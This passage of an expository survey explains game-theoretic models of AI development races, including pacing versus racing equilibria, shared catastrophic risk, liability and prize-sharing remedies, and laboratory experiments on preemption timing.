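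Once the detection rate falls below β, the required odds stay at 0.074, so even slower news does not make the joint halt any easier. The most tempting deviation is then to halt a little later than planned, and the speed of the news does not affect whether this delay is advantageous.

If the odds that a rival is rational are below about 0.049, every equilibrium is an endless race, however quickly the firms learn of a halt. The ceiling in the original model therefore depends on both immediate observation and each firm's confidence that its rival is rational.

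### When rivals know each other's capabilities

News about a rival's capability can also raise or lower the danger, for a different reason. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) analyzes a race between states to introduce a powerful military technology that may cause a disaster for all of them. In its static model, each state chooses once how much performance to give up for safety, so no state can wait for news or respond to it.

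When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins, but states that learn they are close cut more corners.

The balance depends on how decisive a small lead is. If the state with the higher performance always wins, the outcome depends heavily on the gap in capability, measured here in units of the performance a state would gain by abandoning safety altogether. Assuming that a state values a rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own, the formulas in the article's 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give a 90% chance of disaster for a gap of 0.09 and a 50% chance for a gap of 0.45. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

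Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier found that, in this extreme case, public knowledge of capabilities could be more dangerous than private knowledge. The 2022 draft shows that the result depends on decisiveness. In one numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous only when the decisiveness parameter is above about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. Below it, public knowledge is safer because most pairs of states learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile. States that know only their own capability continue to take risks in case the race is close.

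## Races in which firms can pause and restart

The ceiling on the scaling race holds only if firms cannot restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh expected that threats to resume could lead firms to race past the ceiling, but could also keep both firms to an early stop that they prefer. Their September 2026 follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart at any time.

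In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). That September, Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

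### A race against a moving threshold

At every date, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (one level of capability per period). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms cannot affect the threshold. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its hazard rate stays constant or rises as the frontier gets further above the threshold.

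Firms in this race face state risk, whereas firms in the scaling race faced only transition risk. Firms that pause above the threshold therefore remain in danger until safety catches up.

A firm at level x with a rival at level y earns exp(αx − βy) per period, where α is larger than β. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together.

The analysis centers on two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on its position:

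- Two level firms below the threshold race up to it, then advance along it at speed g.
- Two level firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm ahead does whatever is best for it given that, which may be to wait.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that depend only on the current state, here the two capabilities and the threshold, and that are optimal from every possible state. A firm following such a strategy cannot punish its rival for past actions that do not affect the current state, but it can respond to its rival's lead, because the lead is part of the state.

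Defining play in continuous time again takes care, because the same strategies can fit more than one path. Suppose each firm races except when its capability exactly equals the threshold, where it paces. Two firms that start below the threshold will reach it together. They could then stay there, but they could also race straight past it, because a firm's speed at a single instant does not affect its capability. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm value a pair of strategies by the best path that fits them, and in the equilibria they construct, a single path is best for both firms.

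### When racing and pacing are equilibria

If both firms start at the threshold and pace forever, they face no danger and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). Per unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard may rise as they leave safety behind. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the race, with more weight on the dates that contribute more to the firms' expected profits. With λₑ for the effective hazard, racing is worth

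R = 1/(r − α + β + λₑ).

Two cutoffs divide the possible cases:

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | No equilibrium has the firms pace forever from a level start at the threshold |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

"Equilibrium" here means Markov perfect equilibrium. The result concerns these two profiles and does not rule out other equilibria of the same kind.

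Both cutoffs measure the growth that a firm gives up by pacing. A firm that paces instead of racing advances 1 − g fewer levels per period. For each of those levels, it loses α in profit growth if its rival keeps racing, but only α − β if the rival also paces, because it gains from the rival's slower progress. The danger can therefore be high enough that both firms would be better off if both paced, but too low for either to want to slow down alone.

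In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises by about 6.4 for each level above the threshold. If the firms race, the chance of disaster is 33% within half a period and 80% within a whole one, and the effective hazard is 0.9. (A discount rate of 3 per period is steep, and the numbers are meant to show the logic, not to describe an industry.)

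An effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs. Pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345, yet both profiles are equilibria.

### Why one firm cannot escape the race alone

Suppose first that both firms expect pacing. If one firm speeds up, its rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the first firm never gains a lead. It gives up a safe position worth 0.4 for a race worth 0.345. Each firm therefore keeps to the slower speed without any agreement to enforce it.

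Now suppose each firm expects the other to always race. If the firms start level and one slows down, it falls behind and its rival sets the frontier. The firm that slowed down gives up profit without reducing the danger.

Only a firm with a lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, and only until its rival catches up. Suppose that one firm is exactly at the threshold and its rival is 0.10 levels behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 periods. What the slowdown is worth depends on what the rival does next:

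| What happens | Leader's payoff per unit of its current profit |
|---|---|
| The leader paces, the rival catches up, and both then pace | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader paces, the rival catches up, and both then race | 0.340 |

More precisely, the last figure is 0.3396. Slowing down provides a short period of safety, but then the race begins anyway and the leader has lost its lead. So neither firm can bring about the pacing equilibrium by slowing down first, even though both would prefer it. They would have to change their expectations together.

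When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain even from a temporary slowdown. At an effective hazard of 1.2, for example, racing would be worth 0.313 to the leader, while pacing until caught and then racing would be worth 0.322. The racing profile is then not optimal from every state, but only because a firm with a lead would slow down. If both firms start level and each expects the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by slowing down.

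Firms may race forever even under the pacing profile. In the main example, firms that are level with each other pause if they are less than about 0.65 levels above the threshold and race forever if they are further ahead. If the hazard were a flat 0.9 above the threshold, the values of racing and pacing from the threshold would be unchanged, but the firms would pause only within about 0.06 levels of it. Firms will pause from further away when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because the danger falls as safety catches up and would grow if they kept racing. The effective hazard determines which of the two profiles are equilibria, but not how far above the threshold firms will still pause.

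A large lead can also prevent pacing. With the flat hazard, a firm at the threshold that is more than about 0.29 levels ahead would race forever, even if it knew that its rival would pace after catching up. The firm would have to wait too long and would lose too much of its advantage.

### What makes pacing easier

Fudenberg and Koh prove that making safety progress faster, the hazard higher or firms more patient can only widen the range of cases in which the pacing profile is an equilibrium and narrow the range for racing.

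Faster safety progress works mainly by reducing what firms give up through restraint. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.45, with α and β as before. If g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and only racing is an equilibrium. If g is 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and racing and pacing are both equilibria. If g is 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing is.

If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero at the threshold, faster safety progress also makes a race less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from safety more slowly. In the main example, where g is 0.5, the racing profile is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by at most about 7.5 per level. As g approaches 1, that limit falls only to 4, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

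Patience matters because the danger is greatest late in a race. In the main example, lowering the discount rate r from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium. With a flat hazard, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

All of this takes the speed of safety progress as given. If a pause also sped up safety research, as it can in Gan's model, pausing would be more attractive.

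### When plans can depend on the past

Subgame-perfect equilibria allow more kinds of threats, because firms can respond to anything that has happened. The simplest is a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until one deviates, and then both race forever. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then a firm's best response to a rival that always races.

Under that condition, permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold is a subgame-perfect outcome if and only if each firm prefers pacing to a permanent race at every later point along the threshold. This holds for a much wider class of profit functions than the exponential one. This preference is necessary because a firm can always race and get at least its payoff from a permanent race.

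With exponential profits, the effective hazard must again be at least (1 − g)(α − β), so grim triggers do not make permanent pacing possible at a lower level of danger than the pacing profile does. The hazard in the main example rises without limit, so it fails the grim-trigger condition, but a flat hazard of 0.9 meets it.

When the danger is low, racing can be the only possible outcome. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for firms that start level at the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and

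r + λₑ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

With α at 2 and β at 1, the right side is 5, so a discount rate of 5 and a flat hazard of 0.3 would be enough. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing. With this much discounting, every other path gives the two firms less in total, so at least one firm would get less than its racing payoff.

Without enough discounting, firms may do better by taking turns. Suppose r is 1.2, the hazard is constant at 0.6, and the other numbers are those of the main example. Pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm. But in another subgame-perfect equilibrium, one firm races while the other stands still, and they keep swapping roles in ever longer turns. If either departs from the plan, both race forever. Each firm's expected payoff is more than 5, because a large lead is extremely profitable under exponential profits and the firms take turns having one.

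In this example, the frontier is above the threshold at almost every date, so disaster is certain to happen eventually. By cooperating, the firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a danger that pacing would avoid. Cooperation between firms therefore does not guarantee safety, at least if they consider only their own profits.

Fudenberg and Koh also limit the probability of disaster by any given date in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for firms that start level at the threshold, if r is above α and g is above 1/2. (The main example just misses the second condition.) The argument builds up a payoff that each firm can guarantee itself:

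1. A firm can always secure the racing payoff.
2. If it pauses instead, its rival may continue, but the rival also wants to survive and could return to the threshold and pace for a while. Whatever the rival does must be worth at least as much to it as that.
3. Both firms survive or perish together, so a path that is good for the rival cannot be too bad for the firm that paused. This can raise the payoff the firm can secure.
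4. The rival can rely on the same improved guarantee later on, which makes its safe option more valuable and strengthens the argument each time it is repeated.

If disaster were too likely too soon, the firms' combined profits would be too small to give each of them its guaranteed payoff. This limits the total risk of disaster they can face by any date.

The limit is weak, however, because it rises toward 100% for later dates. It restricts how soon a disaster can come but not whether one comes. The guaranteed payoff can also be far below the value of pacing. With α, β and r as in the main example, g at 0.9 and a flat hazard of 20, the argument raises the guarantee only from the racing payoff of 0.045 to 0.049, whereas pacing is worth 0.476. This increase shows that the firms cannot race forever from the start in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it does not rule out very dangerous equilibria.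 At a hazard of 5, the argument does not raise the guarantee above the racing payoff.

### When rivals see only what has been released

Pacing works in the basic model because a firm cannot gain a lead by speeding up, but it can if its rival notices late. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that develop new systems internally and release them after a fixed lag L. Until release, these systems earn nothing, endanger nobody, and are hidden from rivals.

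Suppose that both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing for L periods and keeps pacing. By then, the first firm is (1 − g)L levels ahead, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. With a flat hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the main example, racing secretly is worth

0.417 − 0.072·exp(−2.4L).

With no lag, this is 0.345, the same as in an open race. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when the lag L is about 0.61. With any longer lag, each firm would secretly race.

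The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on how dangerous the technology is:

| Flat hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing is never an equilibrium |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At or above the upper cutoff of 1, the danger alone deters a firm from racing. It would rather pace even if its rival kept pacing forever and never responded to its racing, so the speed of news does not matter. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, both firms would rather race, so no amount of openness helps. Openness makes a difference only between the two cutoffs.

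These results concern Nash equilibria, not subgame-perfect ones. Revealing internal progress earlier can make pacing possible, but it cannot make firms choose it, because racing by both firms is a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its internal research could shorten the lag. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", mainly to let them check its safety practices and report incidents. In the model, this would help sustain pacing only if rivals also learned how far the company's unreleased systems had advanced. The model also leaves out any danger from systems that a company uses internally before release, and a lag would not delay that danger.

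### What changes when halts are not final

In the scaling race, an early joint halt failed because a halted firm could not respond if its rival continued. A firm that can restart can respond, so holding back early is easier and pacing is possible without a binding agreement.

The option to restart also makes endless racing possible. A permanent halt gives the rival a reason to halt too, but after a pause the rival may still expect the firm to resume, and so may do best to keep racing. Below the upper cutoff, the threat to race is credible, and it can sustain either racing or restraint.

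Fast news therefore no longer rules out an endless race. The discount rate had no effect on the floor or the ceiling, but it matters now because more patient firms are more likely to pace if the hazard rises along the race.

Other conclusions still hold when firms can pause and restart. The gap between the two cutoffs comes from the harm that firms do to each other's profits, as did the gap between the ceiling and the best common stopping date. Firms still have more reason for restraint when the technology is more dangerous, and restraint is still harder when news about a rival arrives late.

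The two models differ in more than reversibility, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The scaling race has no safety threshold that catches up with the firms. A constant hazard cannot stop the scaling race in its version with persistent danger, but it can stop the race in the pacing model, because a firm that stays at the threshold avoids the hazard entirely.

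## When a shared catastrophe does not slow the first mover

In the scaling race, a higher hazard lowers the ceiling, and in the pacing model it favors restraint. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025) considers two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argues that, by contrast, if a failed deployment ruins both states, making the ruin worse does not delay deployment. He revised the paper in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

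### Why the loss cancels

In Tan's model, the state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and creates a value of V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − q the system fails and each state loses D. The two roles are therefore worth

L = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I,

F = SqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected loss, (1 − q)D, is the same in both, so it drops out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds

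I/((1 − 2S)q),

and this is where preemption starts. But leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys only if L is positive, which requires V to exceed

(I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q).

With I = 10, S = 0, q = 0.8 and D = 100, preemption starts at a value of 12.5, but deployment breaks even only at 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At a value of 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so a state that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D doubles to 200, the break-even value rises to 62.5, but preemption still starts at 12.5.

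Two formulas in the revised paper need correcting. Its condition for the region to exist depends on V, but comparing the two thresholds gives

D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)),

which does not. If the follower gets nothing, any positive loss creates the region. If it gets a quarter of the value, D must exceed 25 in the example. The paper also states that the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold rises with D. That difference falls. The width of the region, which is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, rises by (1 − q)/((1 − S)q) for each unit of D, or 0.25 here. This agrees with Tan's statement in words that a worse catastrophe widens the region.

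Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so F is about 0 and the expected loss no longer cancels. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only above 37.5, and that threshold would rise with D. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the argument to a policy audience and describes the shared risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business" for both sides.

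### Can both sides simply wait?

L and F both describe a world in which somebody deploys. To see what happens if neither does, suppose that the states choose once, at a value of 20, and that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival deploys | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | −17 | −14 |
| **Wait** | −20 | 0 |

Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is deploying or waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Both states waiting is an equilibrium throughout the suicide region, because a state that deploys alone there expects a loss. A larger D therefore widens the range of values in which mutual restraint is possible, but it does not move the point where preemption starts.

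*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, makes the same point with a simpler model. If winning is worth W and doom is a loss of D, building alone has a negative expected payoff whenever the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a probability above 10% makes a mutual pause an equilibrium. The essay notes that each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

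This argument treats the decision as if it arose only once. In Tan's model, safety research raises q over time, so a date may come when deployment is worthwhile even for a state that does not fear its rival. Suppose that q = 1 − exp(−0.1t), with t in years, V stays at 40, the discount rate r is 0.05, and the other numbers are as before. A state with no rival would deploy in year 26.4, when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 7%.

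Two rivals cannot both wait that long, because either could deploy a moment earlier and take the whole prize at almost the same risk. As in the adoption example, each rival has reason to plan an earlier date than the other until leading and following are worth the same, which here happens at year 2.9, when qV = I.

| Loss to each state, D | A state with no rival deploys | Chance of catastrophe | The first of two rivals deploys | Chance of catastrophe |
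|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 13.9 | 25% | Year 2.9 | 75% |
| 100 | Year 26.4 | 7% | Year 2.9 | 75% |
| 200 | Year 31.8 | 4% | Year 2.9 | 75% |

When D is 100, rent equalisation leaves each state with an expected loss of 65, discounted to the start. Both would be better off if the technology could never be built. The game played over time supports Tan's conclusion more strongly than his single-date comparison does, because the prospect of later safe deployment destroys the equilibrium in which both wait. If research could never raise q above 78%, deploying alone would never be profitable at this value of V, and both states could wait forever.

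The unraveling also depends on what happens if both states deploy at once, which Tan does not specify. Suppose they split the prize, each bears the full cost, and their systems succeed or fail together. The value of joint deployment then peaks in year 35.8 at 1.1 for each state, while deploying alone in year 26.4 is worth 5.3. A plan to deploy together therefore fails. It would hold only if each state earned at least as much when both deployed at once as it would by deploying alone.

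Waiting together can also work if each state sees the other's preparations and can deploy at the same instant. A state that breaks the agreement then wins only half the prize instead of all of it, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to wait until year 35.8, with a 3% chance of catastrophe. The threat to match a deployment is credible from year 6.9, when half the prize is enough to justify deploying. Before that, deploying is so dangerous that no threat is needed to prevent it. But the rush in year 2.9 remains an equilibrium. If matching took even a day, a state could win everything by going first, and waiting would no longer be an equilibrium.

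### Why danger restrains firms in the scaling race

A firm that halts at the ceiling of the scaling race can count on its rival to halt too, which ends the danger. The firm therefore takes into account the loss it would risk by continuing. But in Tan's model, a state that waits leaves its rival free to deploy, and the same catastrophe may follow.

Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe slows the first mover depends on how its rival responds. If a rival in the scaling race would never stop, a firm could not reduce the danger by stopping, so a higher hazard would give it no reason to do so.

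When AI companies choose how fast to develop, the shared loss cancels out of the decision only in part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much computing power to put into research. Each lab's research adds to the total hazard, so a lab can reduce that hazard by slowing down. But it bears only a third of the combined loss from the hazard it adds, and slowing down lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize.

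In Gan's illustrative calibration, the racing labs take 18 months to develop the technology and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, the same figures as for the single developer in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 4%. At racing speed, another month of delay by the industry would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If there were no prize, each lab would keep slowing down until another month lowered the hazard by only 0.0075, three times the monthly discount rate. The contest for the prize must therefore account for most of the labs' reluctance to slow down at that speed.

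Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

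Firms may also race at an expected loss when they can trade safety for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this happens when the market exceeds a critical size. In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger prize eventually makes deployment profitable, because q does not depend on how hard the states compete.

### When each side thinks itself safer

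If the two sides' systems differ in safety, the loss no longer cancels, but this can make the race worse. Suppose that a state believes its own system would succeed with probability q₁ and its rival's with probability q₂. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better than following when

q₁V + (q₁ − q₂)D > I.

With q₁ at 0.8 and q₂ at 0.75, preemption starts at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If q₂ is 0.7, the state would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. In both cases, a larger D hastens deployment. Each state may believe that its rival's system is the more dangerous one, although they cannot both be right.

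Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. The accident would raise each state's estimate of D, which has no effect if the states think they are equally safe and speeds them up if each thinks it is safer than the other. But an accident could also delay deployment by lowering their estimates of q, the chance of success. If both estimates fell from 0.8 to 0.4, preemption would start at 25 instead of 12.5.

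### Liability and a shared prize

Tan's first remedy is a liability that only the leader pays. If it costs the leader X when deployment fails, preemption starts at

(I + (1 − q)X)/((1 − 2S)q).

A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only above a value of 62.5 in the original example. Tan shows that if the follower gets nothing, the liability must equal 2D, or 200, to raise the preemption threshold to 62.5.

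Nobody could collect a liability payment after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that a state deposit money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. His formula, by contrast, charges the leader only if the system fails. With a one-in-five chance of failure, a liability of 200 amounts to an expected charge of 40, so a deposit of 40 has the same effect if forfeiture is certain.

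Liability delays deployment but does not remove the pressure to deploy at a loss. When X is 200, the leader's break-even value rises from 37.5 to 87.5. A state that preempts at 62.5 still expects to lose 20, and so does its follower.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to distribute exceptional profits from AI. With the original numbers, the follower's share has these effects:

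| Follower's share | Preemption starts at | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |

At 40%, preemption starts at the planner's threshold, where both roles are worth zero. At 45%, deployment is profitable for the leader from 68.2, but up to 125 each state would prefer its rival to pay the cost and go first. The race then becomes a waiting contest. Tan welcomes some excess delay as protection against errors in estimating q and D. Sharing is also difficult because the promise must bind a winner that Tan assumes has gained dominance over its rival.

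In the example where q rises with time, a share of 35% would delay the first deployment from year 2.9 to year 17.9, and a liability of 200 would delay it to year 20.8. Year 20.8 is still 11 years before the best date for the two states together. At Tan's planner threshold, deployment has just stopped being harmful on balance, but waiting longer would still make it better.

### Waiting until the technology is safe

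Waiting together is easier to sustain if safety improves in unpredictable jumps. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. At the third level, deployment always works and is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1 and measures the enmity between the two states.

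Suppose that both states are at the second level and plan to wait for the third. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. If one of them tries the weaker version now, it causes a disaster with probability d. Let s be the probability that the attempt ends the race, by victory or disaster. Trying is not worthwhile if

s·e/2 ≤ d.

If s is 0.5 and d is 0.05, both states can wait, provided that losing is at most a fifth as bad as a disaster. A worse disaster makes waiting easier to sustain, because the race can end without one at the third level. The states do not keep moving earlier to undercut each other, because neither can act just before its rival at almost the same risk. Each must either accept the danger of the second level or wait for a breakthrough whose date nobody knows.

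Stafford and colleagues find that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one level with its rival. The laggard may gamble on deploying its older technology if enmity is high and that technology works fairly well. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely, so the total risk may fall. If enmity is low or the older technology is weak, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk.

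Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, where e is 0.3, states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both choose the safer version if they are level. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

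### Learning from a rival's release

In Tan's model, nobody is left to learn from a failed deployment. In the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release. It can also spend the first period on beta testing, which catches some but not all unsafe systems.

For example, suppose that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. In each period, a safe system earns 1 for a firm alone in the market, while an unsafe one costs it a liability of 1, and firms that release together split these amounts. A firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market if its rival follows later. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these payoffs for two combinations of risk and test quality:

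| | 57% chance that the systems are unsafe, tests catch 90% of unsafe systems | 63% chance that the systems are unsafe, tests catch 75% of unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.145 each | 0.055 each |
| Both test first | 0.161 each | 0.047 each |
| One releases early alone | 0.204 | 0.036 |
| Its rival, which tests first | 0.086 | 0.074 |
| Equilibrium | Both release early | Both test first |

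In the first case, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so competition brings release forward and both earn less than if they had tested. In the second, tests are less reliable and a real release would teach the firms more. They would earn more in total if at least one released early, but each would rather let the other take the risk, so competition delays release.

Expectations can also decide the outcome. If there is a 60% chance that the systems are unsafe and tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, it is an equilibrium for both firms to release early, with a payoff of 0.100 each, and also for both to test first, with a payoff of 0.143 each. Choi and colleagues attribute the early rush to fear of missing out, since a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to.

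The size of the loss matters in this model because each firm pays for the failure of its own product. A firm that waits can see its rival's system fail and keep its own off the market. In the first case in the table, doubling the liability to 2 makes testing first the only equilibrium.

Choi and colleagues derive the liability that would align a monopolist's choice with society's interest. If an unsafe system does total harm D, and a safe one gives consumers a gain of C for each unit of the firm's profit, the liability should be D/(1 + C). For a harm of 30 and a consumer gain of 2, that is 10. The liability is less than the full harm because the firm captures only part of the benefit.

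Even under the right liability, two firms may still race to release. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing the first mover's advantage and encouraging technical diversity, for example by supporting openly available models and giving academic researchers more computing power. Where fear of missing out drives the rush, they suggest regulators may need to control early releases directly.

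## Evidence from laboratories and markets

Researchers have tested the theory of preemption and attrition in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers, mostly students, and against the histories of industries. Experimenters set every payoff and can compare behavior with an exact prediction, but researchers studying markets have to estimate the payoffs before they can judge how much of the timing is strategic.

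### Racing to invest first

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) paid 72 students to choose when to invest in a project whose value moved randomly. The value started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% five times a second, with a slight upward trend, and the project could disappear at any moment. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80, and investing earned the value minus the cost. The students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, then 10 more alone.

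The sessions used two settings for the trend and the chance that the project would disappear. A lone investor should wait until the value exceeds the cost by 50% in one setting and by 80% in the other, which is 97.5 or 117 for a cost of 65. An investor with the same cost and two rivals should invest at 70 or below in either setting.

With rivals, the median investment came at a value of about 66 or 67, and the distribution of investments was close to the prediction. Without rivals, the medians were about 80 and 87. Lone investors mostly acted sooner than they should have, so rivalry brought investment forward by less than the theory predicts.

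The setting made no detectable difference once the students had rivals. This also fits the theory, because a player who expects a rival to invest soon has little reason to care whether the project might disappear later. But the two settings differed in both trend and hazard, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either.

The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. When the student with the second-lowest cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 for an average pair of neighboring costs.

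In equilibrium, the markup over cost shrinks by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, but most of the evidence suggests that students followed a simpler rule and added a similar markup whatever their cost. This cost them little, since in simulations the best fixed markup earned within a cent per round of what the equilibrium strategy earned.

With practice, the students came to invest too early. Against the rivals they faced, the best fixed markup was 7.5 points. The average markup started close to that, at 7.1 points in one setting and 7.8 in the other, but the fitted trends imply that it had fallen to about 4.4 and 2.7 by the last round with rivals. In one setting, the earlier investing continued after the rounds with rivals ended. Lone investors acted at an average value of 96 before those rounds and 79 afterwards.

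### When players can see each other move

The students in that experiment had to wait until the round was over to learn when their rivals had invested. In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) compared hidden moves with visible ones, with 192 students in 16 sessions.

Six traders each held an asset whose price rose by 2% every half second. At a random moment, the asset's true value stopped growing, but the price kept rising. After a delay that differed from trader to trader, each received a message that the price was now too high. The first three to sell received their selling price, and the other three received only the true value.

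In equilibrium, each trader waits for a fixed time after the message. The wait is long if the messages are spread over a long period, because nobody can then tell when the others will sell. If traders can see sales, the first sale should set off an immediate rush for the two remaining places.

The results below come from the last 25 of 45 rounds. All times are in periods of about half a second.

| | Messages spread over 90 periods, sales hidden | Messages spread over 50 periods, sales hidden | Messages spread over 90 periods, sales visible |
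|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait of the first seller after the message | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| Observed wait of the first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Predicted gap between first and second sale | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Observed gap | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Predicted time from the end of growth in true value to the third sale | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Observed time | 43.3 | 26.5 | 32.3 |

The second sale followed the first after about 2 seconds when sellers could see each other's sales and after about 12 seconds when they could not. But visibility did not significantly change how long the first seller waited, although the theory predicts a much shorter wait.

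The first seller's wait understates how patient the traders were, because the least patient tend to sell first and a round ended before some of the others had acted. Correcting for this in the treatments with hidden sales, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated an average wait of 17 periods when messages were spread over 90 periods and 11 when they were spread over 50. Traders therefore waited longer when messages were more spread out, as predicted, but the increase was only about a third of the predicted amount.

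Some behavior did not fit the model. In more than 10% of rounds with the longer spread, three traders had sold before the true value stopped growing. Traders also sold sooner after the message if the price had been rising for a long time before it, although in the model that duration is irrelevant. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some traders sold once the price reached a level that satisfied them.

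*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* repeated the experiment with two groups of subjects. Delays were again shorter than predicted, but they moved closer to the prediction with practice. They were also shorter when subjects decided as the game unfolded than when they committed to a selling time in advance.

### Outlasting a rival

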